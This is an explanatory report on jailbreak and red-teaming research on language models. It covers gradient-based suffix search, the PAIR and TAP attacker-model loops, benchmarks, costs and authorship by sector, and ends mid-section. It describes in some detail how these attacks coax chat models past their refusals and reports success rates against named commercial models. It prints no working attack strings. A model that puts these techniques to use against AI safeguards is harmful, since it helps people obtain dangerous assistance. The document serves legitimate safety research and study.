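# Who does jailbreak and red-teaming research on language models: universities, AI companies and others since 2023

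## What is jailbreak research, and what did it grow out of?

Jailbreak research studies inputs that get an AI chat model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse, such as directions for making a weapon. It is a branch of red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. The subject took its present shape in 2023, within months of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, but many of its ideas and a good number of its researchers come from older work on fooling image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. University groups could do that older work from start to finish on their own equipment, whereas much of the newer work concerns products that a handful of companies own. Jailbreak research is therefore a useful case for examining how much AI safety research can happen outside the companies that build AI systems.

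### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. It may retain some of what that writing contained, including dangerous chemistry, and after pretraining alone it has no consistent tendency to withhold that information. Given a harmful question, it continues with text that would plausibly come next, which may well be an answer.

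The developer then trains the model on sample conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. Next, the developer usually applies reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. The scores are based on comparisons of different answers to the same request, made by people or by other models used in their place. Refusals score higher for harmful requests, but helpful answers score higher for ordinary ones, since a model that refused everything would be useless.

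Training of this kind teaches the model a tendency to refuse harmful requests. It does not reliably erase the underlying knowledge, and it does not install a rule that the model must check before answering. The model usually refuses requests that resemble its training examples, but it may not refuse one presented in an unfamiliar way. Developers therefore add further safeguards against harmful help: filters that screen what users send and what the model returns, and monitoring that flags suspicious accounts. An attack that works on the model alone can fail against the finished product because it must also get past the filters.

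Attacks also differ in reach. A universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, is more serious than getting one answer to one forbidden question, because whoever has it can ask follow-up questions. Papers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which the attack gets the model to comply. Someone has to judge what counts as complying, since answers can be vague, half right or confidently wrong.

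### Open weights and APIs

The attacks an outsider can try depend heavily on how the developer released the model. Some developers, including Meta with its Llama models and the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish open weights, which means anyone can download the model's parameters (the billions of numbers set during training) and run and inspect the model on their own machines. Others keep the parameters private and sell access through an API, an interface that lets outsiders send text to the closed model and get answers back.

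A researcher with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the output would shift with each small change to the input, and use them to steer the search for an attack. The researcher can also repeat an experiment a year later on exactly the same model. With black-box access, the kind an API gives, the researcher sees only the model's answers. Each attempt costs money, the company can see it, and the model behind the interface may change without notice. Researchers use both labels loosely. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) collected papers that all used the term "white-box" but differed on whether such an attacker also knows the training data.

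Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing, so a jailbreak of an open model is seldom a great danger in itself. Researchers care about these jailbreaks largely because they sometimes transfer, meaning that an attack developed on one model also works on another, including one whose weights the researchers have never seen.

### The six sectors

The simplest way to sort the people who do this research is by sector, meaning the kind of organization they work for.

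| Sector | Who belongs to it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| University | Academic staff and students | Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, ETH Zurich |
| Frontier developer | Companies that train the most capable general models | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Other company | Security firms, start-ups and the rest of the technology industry | Gray Swan AI, Norton, Robust Intelligence (part of Cisco since 2024) |
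| Nonprofit | Research organisations outside universities and business | Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, METR |
| Government institute | State bodies that test AI models | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| None | Independent researchers and hobbyists | The software developer Simon Willison; the pseudonymous jailbreaker "Pliny the Liberator" |

The borders between sectors are partly a matter of judgement. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) group Meta and Microsoft with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as leading AI companies, though a stricter reader might leave one or both out. Their university group consists of six American institutions, so the comparison excludes Swiss and Chinese laboratories. A single paper can also span sectors. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has six authors, who worked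 at the University of Liechtenstein, King's College London, Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence, so a sector has to be assigned to each author rather than to the paper.

### Adversarial examples

Before chat models, most research on attacking machine-learning systems dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong. The alteration is usually tiny. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) measures it as the distance ‖x − x′‖ between a real picture x and its altered version x′. This distance can be so small that the two pictures look the same to a person, yet the network labels x correctly and x′ incorrectly. The standard example is a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after an invisible change, with 99.3% confidence according to *When DNNs go wrong* (2017).

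One of the two papers that founded the field was *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), presented at a conference in 2014. They treated the attack as an optimisation problem, looking for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give it a label chosen by the attacker, while keeping every pixel within its allowed range. Solving this exactly is impractical, so they used an approximate method, which worked on every network they studied and every image they tried. In one set of altered photographs, the wrong label was "ostrich" for every image, though the photographs looked ordinary.

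As a control, Szegedy and colleagues covered handwritten digits in random noise until people could barely read them. A network still got about half of them right. It got none of the adversarial digits right, although those had changed far less. The direction of the change therefore mattered much more than its size, which made the finding hard to dismiss as mere fragility. They also found that adversarial digits transferred between networks. Digits altered to fool one network fooled separately trained networks between 2% and 87% of the time, depending on the pair.

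A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation for the flaw and an attack that needed much less computation. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas many people had suspected their nonlinearity. The simplest linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of n inputs by a tiny amount ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, and the weights have an average size of m, the total moves by ε × m × n. Each change is too small to see, but an image can have many thousands of inputs, and the shift in the total grows with their number.

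If deep networks behave roughly like this near any given image, a single calculation of the gradient should show which way to push every pixel, and it did. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) attributes the method's speed to its needing only one backward pass through the network, where earlier attacks needed many. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the attack raised one kind of network's error rate to 89.4%. The speed also helped with defence, because Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new adversarial examples throughout training and teach the network to label them correctly. A network of the same kind trained this way had an error rate of 17.9% under attack. Its average confidence in its wrong answers was still high, at 81.4%.

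The field started largely inside Google, though universities later published thousands of papers in it. Of the seven people who wrote the 2013 paper, three worked at Google, two at New York University and one, Ian Goodfellow, at the University of Montreal. The seventh, Rob Fergus, listed both New York University and Facebook as his employers. By the time of the second paper, Goodfellow had moved to Google, where both his co-authors also worked.

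### Why a university could do all of it

Almost nothing in those two papers required a company's resources. Some of the networks for digits had only a few hundred units, and a student could train one in minutes. The larger image networks, such as the University of Toronto's AlexNet, had public designs that others could rebuild. The images came from public collections: MNIST for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 for small photographs, and ImageNet for large ones. Most laboratories could not have carried out the attack on a network of about a billion parameters, which Google researchers had trained on some ten million YouTube images, but the paper's main conclusions would stand without that experiment.

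Scoring was also easy. Every picture in these collections has a correct label, so a program can count how often the classifier's output differs from it, and nobody has to judge whether an answer was harmful. Two groups could run the same attack on the same images and expect nearly the same number, which made it easy to publish a better attack or defence and easy for others to check it.

Researchers normally owned the models they attacked, so they had white-box access, and many of them assumed it in their papers. *When DNNs go wrong* describes an early attack that did not need it. The attacker only had to submit an image and see the predicted class, and researchers used the attack against classifiers hosted by Amazon, Google and the start-up MetaMind. But attacks on hosted services were one kind of experiment among many, and a laboratory could do leading research without ever testing a commercial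 system.

That convenience made the research less realistic, as people in industry noticed. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compared the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks with a survey of 271 practitioners and found research "often too generous with the attacker", who seldom has so much information in real settings. Meanwhile, companies outside the big laboratories were doing little about security. Comissoneru, Swann and Xia (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, surveyed 28 organisations, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. For most of the decade, researchers typically attacked public benchmarks and treated the risk to actual products as a side issue.

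### How large the field became

The best map of the older literature comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that groups scientific papers into clusters based on which papers cite each other. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) started with keywords such as "adversarial example" and "safe exploration". They selected 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI, then narrowed these to 13 by reading titles. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of the 13 and dropped those in which fewer than 40% of the papers looked relevant. This left eight clusters, with 15,197 papers on robustness, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and reward learning (teaching a system its goals through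 interaction with people).

Three of the eight clusters are about robustness. By far the largest has 4,406 papers, almost all on making adversarial examples or defending against them. Toner and Acharya judged 96% of them relevant, plus or minus ten points. The second has 967 papers on a mix of adversarial examples and ways of corrupting training data, and the third has 781 on testing and verifying machine-learning systems. The clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014. The number grows slowly from around 2015 and rapidly from around 2017. Grouping by citation catches papers that don't use the expected vocabulary, but it misses relevant work in clusters about other subjects, and the data stop in 2021.

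Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who spent years at Google and moved to Anthropic in 2025, kept a public list of every adversarial-example paper he could find on the preprint server arXiv. A simple word-based classifier suggested candidates, and he removed those that were not mainly about the subject. His reading guide for newcomers, last revised in November 2019, put the full list at more than 1,000 papers (Carlini, 2018). The list had 13,697 entries by September 2025, when he stopped updating it, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, in which a research group in Tokyo announced that it was taking over the list.

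The group continues the list automatically, using a classifier trained on Carlini's entries. The classifier weights the words in a new paper by how distinctive they are and uses them to estimate the probability that the paper belongs. Every paper that scores 40% or more is added, and the page updates weekly. By 1 September 2026, Waseda University had added 2,806 papers in just under a year, including 226 from August. On papers held back from training, the classifier would rank a true entry above a non-entry 99.8% of the time. But the 40% threshold is lenient. A paper on detecting SQL injection, an old attack on websites, scored 73%, although nothing in its title suggests adversarial examples.

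The sum of 13,697 and 2,806 doesn't measure the size of the image-classifier field or of jailbreak research. Recent entries include attacks on traffic-sign recognition and malware detectors alongside defences against jailbreaks of chat models, because these subjects share vocabulary and the classifier used to sort entries relies on it. The lists are good evidence that the older field kept growing after chat models arrived, but they don't reliably show how much either subject contributes to the growth.

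### The missing figure on company authorship

None of these collections shows how much of the work companies did. Toner and Acharya divided their papers by country, and the Waseda page lists names without employers. No one appears to have counted the older robustness literature by sector.

The closest available substitute is a study of machine learning in general. In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, Hagendorff and Meding (2020) sorted 10,772 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019 by the institutions in their headings. Purely academic papers were always the largest group, but their share fell by about 2.9 percentage points a year. The share of papers with both academic and company authors rose by 3.6 points a year, and the share of purely company papers barely changed. Company papers led academic ones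 by 11.5 points in their use of the fashionable words "adversarial" or "reinforcement".

That lead is weak evidence about attacks. "Adversarial" was also part of the name of a very popular technique for generating images, the generative adversarial network, and "reinforcement" belongs to a different subject. The search covered bibliographies too, so a paper could match just by citing someone else's work. The general baseline is also uncertain. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021) gathers informal counts that put the share of papers with a company author at one major conference at 20–25% in 2017 and 45% in 2018, while a count covering that conference and another in 2019 gave 22.2%. These differences probably reflect different methods more than real change.

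The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, estimated that researchers published about 30,000 articles on AI safety as a whole between 2017 and 2022. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford among the biggest producers, and ranks Google first for highly cited articles. The two founding papers fit that pattern, but robustness is only one part of what ETO measured, so the match is weak evidence at best.

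### What changed in 2023

Banks, mail providers and social networks had always kept their fraud and spam detectors closed to outsiders. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking machine learning from four top security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and remarked on how hard it was to find a real system open to research. Academics could work without that access because they wanted to know how neural networks fail, and a classifier that anyone could download was a reasonable example to study.

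In early 2023, universities could not download any model that fairly represented GPT-4. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published that March, left out the model's size, architecture and training data, and training a comparable model would have cost far more than any academic budget allowed. Researchers could also no longer check results automatically, because no answer key lists the correct reply to a request for help with a crime. Attacks no longer had to be small or invisible. A jailbreaker can type anything, which gives a patient person a real chance of succeeding by hand, but automated search is harder than it was with images because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed gradually.

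In 2022, Anthropic and DeepMind published red-teaming studies of their own language models, to which they had full access. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues asked whether models that refuse harmful requests still refuse when an adversary designs the input. The automated text attacks of the time were too weak to answer this, but altered images easily broke models that accept pictures. A gradient-based search for text attacks followed that summer. Funding and attention were growing too, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* records an especially big jump in AI safety research for 2023. But the systems that most needed attacking now belonged to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and a few others, and nearly everyone else could only send them messages and read the replies.

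## How could university groups attack models they did not own?

University groups attacked models whose internals they could not access in two ways. Some developed an attack on an open-weight model, whose weights they could inspect, and then tried it on a closed one. Others used a second language model to automate the trial and error that a human jailbreaker does by hand, which requires little more than an API account. Both methods appeared in the second half of 2023, and a small laboratory could afford either. Two shared benchmarks followed in early 2024 because published success rates had become very hard to compare.

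### Searching for a suffix on an open model

The first method came from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023). The attack adds a string of text, called a suffix, to the end of an unchanged harmful request. A program finds the suffix by changing it piece by piece and keeping the changes that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand had already noticed that a model that begins by agreeing usually goes on to comply.

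The search needs white-box access because it uses the model's gradient, which black-box access does not provide, to narrow down the possible changes. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and any of tens of thousands of tokens could go in each position, so testing them all would take far too long. Tokens cannot change gradually as pixels can, so the gradient does not directly identify the best one. Zou and colleagues therefore used it only to shortlist promising swaps, then ran the model on a sample of them to see which helped most.

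Zou and colleagues acknowledged that very little of their method was new. It differed from AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, in one detail of the search, but that detail mattered a good deal. To find a suffix that worked on more than one request, they ran the search on 25 harmful requests at once and then tested the result on 100 others. On a small version of Llama 2, their suffix succeeded with 84% of the unseen requests, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt's.

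### Which closed models the suffixes worked on

For the transfer tests, the researchers searched for suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chat models that other groups had built from Meta's first Llama. They then sent 388 new harmful requests to five closed models, with and without the suffixes.

| Closed model | Request alone | Best short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
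| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column uses a lenient measure of success. It counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked, and for PaLM 2, whose answers varied between tries, the researchers checked up to eight answers each time. The results in the middle column were still surprising, because nobody had shown before that a string of text found automatically on a small free model could bypass the safeguards of several companies' products.

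Part of the explanation is that Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which made it to some extent a copy of GPT-3.5. Research on images had long shown that attacks transfer easily between a model and its copy. Zou and colleagues raised this themselves and proposed testing it by building similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether the success rates rose. If they were right about the cause, the GPT-3.5 figure overstates how well attacks transfer between unrelated models. Some of the refusals behind Claude 2's low figure may have come from a filter, because Anthropic's chat website seemed to screen requests before the model saw them, while its API did not.

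Before publishing, the researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They expected the printed examples to stop working as a result. They released their code but did not quote a full suffix in the paper, and argued that any determined team would have found the technique anyway.

Only some of the paper's authors worked at universities. Matt Fredrikson was at Carnegie Mellon. Andy Zou split his time between Carnegie Mellon and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit where Zifan Wang also worked. Zico Kolter was at Carnegie Mellon and the Bosch Center for AI, part of the German engineering company. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr were at Google DeepMind, a company whose product the paper attacked. Later papers cite it with four authors, leaving out Carlini and Nasr, so they probably joined for a revised version. If an author with two employers counts half for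 each, universities account for half of the authorship in the four-author version and a third in the six-author one.

The Center for AI Safety provided much of the computing. Funders of the research included DARPA, the US Air Force and Army research offices, and the National Science Foundation. Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson later founded the security company Gray Swan AI.

### Having one model attack another

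Suffixes tend to look like gibberish and take very many attempts to find. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid both problems with a method called PAIR. All six authors worked at the University of Pennsylvania.

PAIR uses three models. An attacker model receives a harmful goal and writes a message meant to get the target model, the one being tested, to fulfill it. A third model, the judge, checks whether the target's answer complies. If it does not, the attacker receives its own message, the answer and the verdict, and writes a new version. The messages are ordinary sentences, and no step requires access to the target's internals.

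The researchers allowed at most 90 queries for each of 100 harmful requests. PAIR succeeded with 48% of the requests on GPT-4, averaging 23.7 queries per success, and with 73% on Google's Gemini Pro, averaging 23.5. It succeeded with only 3% on Claude 1, 4% on Llama 2 and none on Claude 2. For comparison, a suffix search takes about 256,000 queries per request.

Readable messages were also harder to block. The researchers tested a filter that rejects statistically unlikely text. On Vicuna, it cut the success rate of suffixes from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%.

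*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, December 2023) improved on PAIR with a method called TAP. PAIR's attacker revises one message at a time, while TAP's writes several variants of each. An evaluator model discards off-topic variants before they reach the target, and the best of the rest become starting points for the next round. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP had a success rate of 84%, which fell to 48% without the multiple variants. Without the discarding, the success rate was 72% and the number of queries more than doubled.

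Mehrotra and colleagues also reran PAIR under their own conditions, on 50 harmful requests, so the two methods can be compared directly. The table gives the success rate and the average number of queries to the target per request.

| Target | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60%, 39.6 queries | 90%, 28.8 queries |
| GPT-4o | 78%, 40.3 queries | 94%, 16.2 queries |
| Gemini Pro | 81%, 11.3 queries | 96%, 12.4 queries |
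| Claude 3 Opus | 24%, 55.0 queries | 60%, 116.2 queries |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0%, 60.0 queries | 4%, 66.4 queries |

GPT-4 judged whether the attacks succeeded. When the researchers checked its verdicts by hand, they found a false positive rate of 13%, so the true success rates are probably somewhat lower. TAP still had the highest success rate in the hand count.

TAP came mostly from Robust Intelligence, a security start-up where Paul Kassianik, Blaine Nelson, Hyrum Anderson and Yaron Singer worked. Anay Mehrotra divided his time between the start-up and Yale, Manolis Zampetakis was at Yale, and Amin Karbasi was at Yale and Google Research. Anderson had also helped write *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, and TAP too works without computing gradients.

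### How quickly the suffixes stopped transferring

Both teams tested suffix search for comparison, and their results showed that it had become less effective. Chao and colleagues took suffixes that worked on Vicuna and tried them on late 2023 and early 2024 versions of the closed models. The suffixes still succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-3.5, but only 4% of the time on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, and never on Claude. Mehrotra and colleagues ran a similar test with 50 suffixes. Four worked on GPT-3.5, and none worked on GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus.

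The drop on GPT-4 from 34.5% to zero comes from two tests that are not directly comparable, since the requests, the judges and the way of producing the suffixes all differed. Mehrotra and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had updated its models to resist the attack, but they could not check. An outsider can see that an attack has stopped working, but not whether the company retrained the model, added a filter or changed something unrelated.

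Plain-language messages transferred better to other models. In the same test by Mehrotra and colleagues, 31 of the 45 TAP messages that had worked on GPT-4 also worked on GPT-4o, and five worked on Claude 3 Opus. Chao and colleagues attribute this to companies training their models on similar text, so a message that works on one model because of its meaning may well work on another, while gibberish exploits quirks of the particular model used to find it.

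### Why the field needed benchmarks

Published success rates for suffix search on the small version of Llama 2 varied widely. Zou and colleagues reported 84% with a universal suffix and 56% with a separate suffix for each request. Mehrotra and colleagues quoted 54% from an early version of the PAIR paper, but the July 2024 revision of that paper gives 2%. The attack and the model were nominally the same, but the requests, the judge and other details of the test differed.

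Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, set out to fix this. Among earlier papers they counted at least nine different ways of running the test, and they showed how much an apparently trivial choice could matter. The attack success rate is simple to write down:

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here xᵢ is one of N attack messages, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer, y is the harmful behaviour the attacker wants, and c is a judge that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The formula does not specify a maximum length for the model's answer. Mazeika and colleagues found that this limit alone could change the success rate by up to 30%, and earlier papers had not used a consistent limit.

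HarmBench standardises such details. It has 510 harmful behaviours, 100 for developing attacks and 410 only for testing them, so that researchers cannot tune an attack to the behaviours it will be tested on. It also includes a classifier that judges whether an attack succeeded. The team ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, and found that no attack worked against all of them, no defence stopped every attack, and larger models were no harder to break than smaller ones.

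Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) built a smaller benchmark, *JailbreakBench*, that spring. It pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, to catch defences that refuse everything. It also includes a public leaderboard and an archive of the messages that earlier attacks had produced. Other groups had often kept such messages private for fear of misuse, so outsiders could not check their results.

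The team compared six automated judges with human labels. Three experts labelled 200 attack messages and answers, agreeing with one another about 95% of the time, and the researchers added 100 harmless examples. The judge used by Zou and colleagues, which looks for set phrases, agreed with people only 56% of the time and counted 64.2% of the failures as successes. GPT-4 and an open Llama 3 model both agreed about 90% of the time. HarmBench's classifier agreed 78.3% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the statement in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) that it performs about as well as GPT-4. The classifier may match GPT-4 on HarmBench's own examples but do less well on others.

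A small group could take the requests, the judge and the earlier results from JailbreakBench, and only had to run its own attack. The benchmark also worked entirely through cloud services, so the group did not need its own graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large models. Within two months of the preliminary release, Google's Gemini team had also used the benchmark's requests to test Gemini 1.5.

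The benchmark teams were larger than the attack teams and came from more organizations. The table below counts each author as one point, split between employers if the author lists two. It groups Google Research with frontier developers and Microsoft with other companies.

| Work | Authors | University | Nonprofit | Frontier developer | Other company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix search | 6 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
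| PAIR | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TAP | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| HarmBench | 12 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| JailbreakBench | 12 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

HarmBench had university authors from Illinois, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, and its nonprofit authors were all from the Center for AI Safety. JailbreakBench had authors from the University of Pennsylvania, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, and one from Sony AI. Universities hold 26 of the 43 points overall. Five famous papers are not a representative sample of the field, but they show that "academic" attack research was a joint effort between universities and other organizations from the start, and that frontier developers had a small part in it.

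### What an attack paper cost in 2023 and 2024

Suffix search was the expensive option. Chao and colleagues measured 1.8 hours per request on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, using 72 gigabytes of its memory. At that rate, 100 requests would keep one GPU busy for about seven and a half days. That would cost $360 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which is not a figure from the paper. A universal suffix spreads the cost over many requests, but the search has to run on several models at once and needs more memory.

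The hardware needed for gradient attacks is affordable for a well-equipped computer science department, but less so for a student with a laptop. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) gives this hardware requirement as one reason why researchers turned to black-box methods.

Those methods cost very little. PAIR took 34 seconds and about $0.03 per success with Vicuna as the target, so a run of 100 requests comes to a few dollars at most. Attacks on commercial models cost more, but Mehrotra and colleagues put TAP's cost at under $3 per harmful request on each of six closed models, with GPT-4 as the evaluator. Their 50 requests therefore cost less than $150 per model and less than $900 for all six. The methods needed no GPU as long as every model involved was available through an API.

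None of these papers reports how long the work took, but their dates give a rough idea. PAIR appeared eleven weeks after suffix search and included a comparison with it. TAP followed less than two months after PAIR, and turning PAIR into TAP took only a few extra lines of code. A team of six or seven people, some surely part-time, could therefore produce a leading attack in one university term. Formal publication was much slower, and by the time PAIR came out at a security conference in 2025, OpenAI had replaced the GPT-4 version used in the PAIR experiments.

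All this leaves out salaries, failed ideas and the resources that researchers got for free. The barrier to entry was low partly because organisations outside the universities had already paid for the expensive parts. Meta had trained Llama, other groups had turned it into Vicuna, and the Center for AI Safety lent its computers.

### What had changed by 2026

Most attacks in the newer literature need only an API. In *SoK* (May 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues compared 34 published attacks. Eleven of the paper's twelve authors work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and one works at Microsoft. By their classification, 25 of the attacks require only sending messages to the target model and reading its answers. Three also require a stand-in model, and six, all from 2023 or 2024, require full white-box access. The attacks' creators have published code for 28 of the 34.

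Xu and colleagues then ran 13 of the attacks on ten models. The newer closed models resisted them much better than the old ones. The average success rate was 59.2% on GPT-3.5, compared with 16.8% on OpenAI's o1-mini and 23.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. PAIR's success rate fell from 67.5% on GPT-3.5 to 14% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But a determined attacker would choose the most effective of the 13, which still succeeded with 79.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.5% of those to o1-mini.

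Large open models had not improved in the same way. About 62% of the attacks worked on each of DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, roughly the same rate as for much older models. This is a problem for anyone who develops attacks on open models, because the models they can inspect are becoming less like the ones they want to test. An attack that works on DeepSeek-V3 may only exploit a weakness that Anthropic or OpenAI has already fixed.

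The original suffixes very probably no longer transfer from open models to others. They had stopped working on GPT-4 by 2024, and a simple filter can spot most of them. There is little evidence about other attacks. Xu and colleagues measured transfer only to three open models, where the average success rate ranged from 3.7% to 43.4% depending on the attack. They also divided the success rate on the new model by the rate on the original one to get a transfer ratio. PAIR's ratio was 1.34, so its messages worked better on the new models than on the one they were written for. Xu and colleagues think this happens when the original model is better defended than the new one. If so, attacks transfer most easily from better-defended models to less-defended ones, while a university group that starts from an open model needs them to transfer to a better-defended one.

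The newest closed models these studies attacked date from early 2025, and the companies have since replaced all of them, so the results are weak evidence of how well attacks transfer to the products on sale at the end of 2026. Transfer also matters less than it did, since a group with an API account can attack a product directly.

Direct attacks still take little compute. Xu and colleagues found that each attack on a small Llama 3 model used between 889 and 444,005 tokens and took between 10 seconds and 11 minutes. PAIR used about 74,000 tokens. However, an attack that often succeeds on a model without added defences isn't necessarily dangerous. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models and found that some of the most successful relied on simple tricks that existing defences could easily block.

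The largest recent change is in the labour needed to reproduce published attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that reads a jailbreak paper and writes a working version of the attack. All four authors work at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and two have second posts at Tsinghua and the University of Melbourne. The agents reproduced 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each, including eight that had no official code, only the text of the paper. Their success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, and about as many were higher as lower. The study considered only papers that had used one of two standard sets of requests, so the agents might have more trouble with less standardised papers.

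This removes much of the work of comparing a new attack with old ones, which used to take an engineer days or weeks. Researchers still have to come up with ideas worth testing, and new papers often start from old ones. *TRAP* (October 2026), for example, combines a search tree like TAP's with reinforcement learning. Some researchers complain that much of the later work is repetitive.

A new academic attack requires an API budget, a model to write the messages, another to judge the answers, and an account that the company doesn't close. Using the account for attacks also carries legal risks. The companies under attack supply several of these resources themselves. TAP used GPT-4 as its judge, and Fang and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to plan each reproduction, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex to check it.

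## What do AI companies test in-house, and how much do they publish?

Companies were red teaming chat models before most university groups were. In 2022, the year before suffix search and PAIR were published, DeepMind and Anthropic each published a large study of attacks on their own models. Much of what outsiders now learn about in-house testing comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. These can describe a lot of testing, but they rarely give enough detail for anyone to repeat it.

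### Two company studies from 2022

DeepMind's study came first, in February. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one model to write questions for a chatbot and a smaller one to mark the replies as offensive or harmless. The chatbot ran on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. It gave offensive replies to 18,444 of half a million questions, or 3.7%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model for drawing offensive replies. The rate rose above 40%, but the questions became repetitive. Asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it was very effective at drawing offensive replies, and 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible".

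PAIR later used the same three-part arrangement, but had its attacker revise each message that failed.

Only DeepMind could run part of the study, because it required the chatbot's training data. The team found 1,709 replies that repeated 13 consecutive words from that data. Perez and colleagues listed four advantages of an in-house team: it can run as many tests as its computers allow, has the parameters and the training data, knows where to expect weaknesses, and can fix a flaw before release. But an outside attacker has to succeed only once, may think of a harm the company overlooked, and can reuse attacks that worked on other models. The researchers printed sample questions and the wording that had generated them, but did not announce a release of the full set in the main text.

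Later that year, Anthropic hired 324 American crowdworkers, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to talk to a model and try to make it behave badly (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). At each turn the worker saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one, which also gave Anthropic data for training safer models. At the end the worker rated the attempt from 0 to 4. The workers made 38,961 attacks, about 80% of which came from some 50 people.

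The workers did not know which of four kinds of model they were testing. The first was a plain language model, and the second was given a prompt with examples of good behaviour. The third generated 16 answers and offered only the two that a scoring model rated least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each kind came in three sizes, up to 52 billion parameters.

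Only the fourth kind of model became harder to attack as it grew. The third was the hardest to attack overall, largely because it gave evasive answers. The prompt made no clear difference, although Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed questions had suggested it would help. A safeguard can therefore do well in tests with fixed questions and still do little against people who adapt their attacks.

It was hard to judge whether an attack had succeeded. When reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, their agreement with the original workers and one another was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers also did not know whether workers who asked about explosives or drugs could tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so they suggested hiring specialist organisations for such subjects. Anthropic now does this.

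Anthropic released the attacks after filtering out possible personal information. Collecting them cost at least $60,000 for crowdworkers alone, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold, far above the API fees for an attack paper such as TAP. Few university groups could have paid to collect this data, and Ganguli and colleagues gave that as one reason for sharing it.

They also said they had hesitated to release the data because someone could use it to train a harmful model, critics could pick out the nastiest examples, and the attacks might expose weaknesses in products already on sale. They wrote that most organisations that do red teaming have "strong counter-incentives to share their findings". The paper mentions a class of role-play attacks that Anthropic's staff had informally found on the fourth kind of model, but the published data do not include them.

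### Two system cards from September 2026

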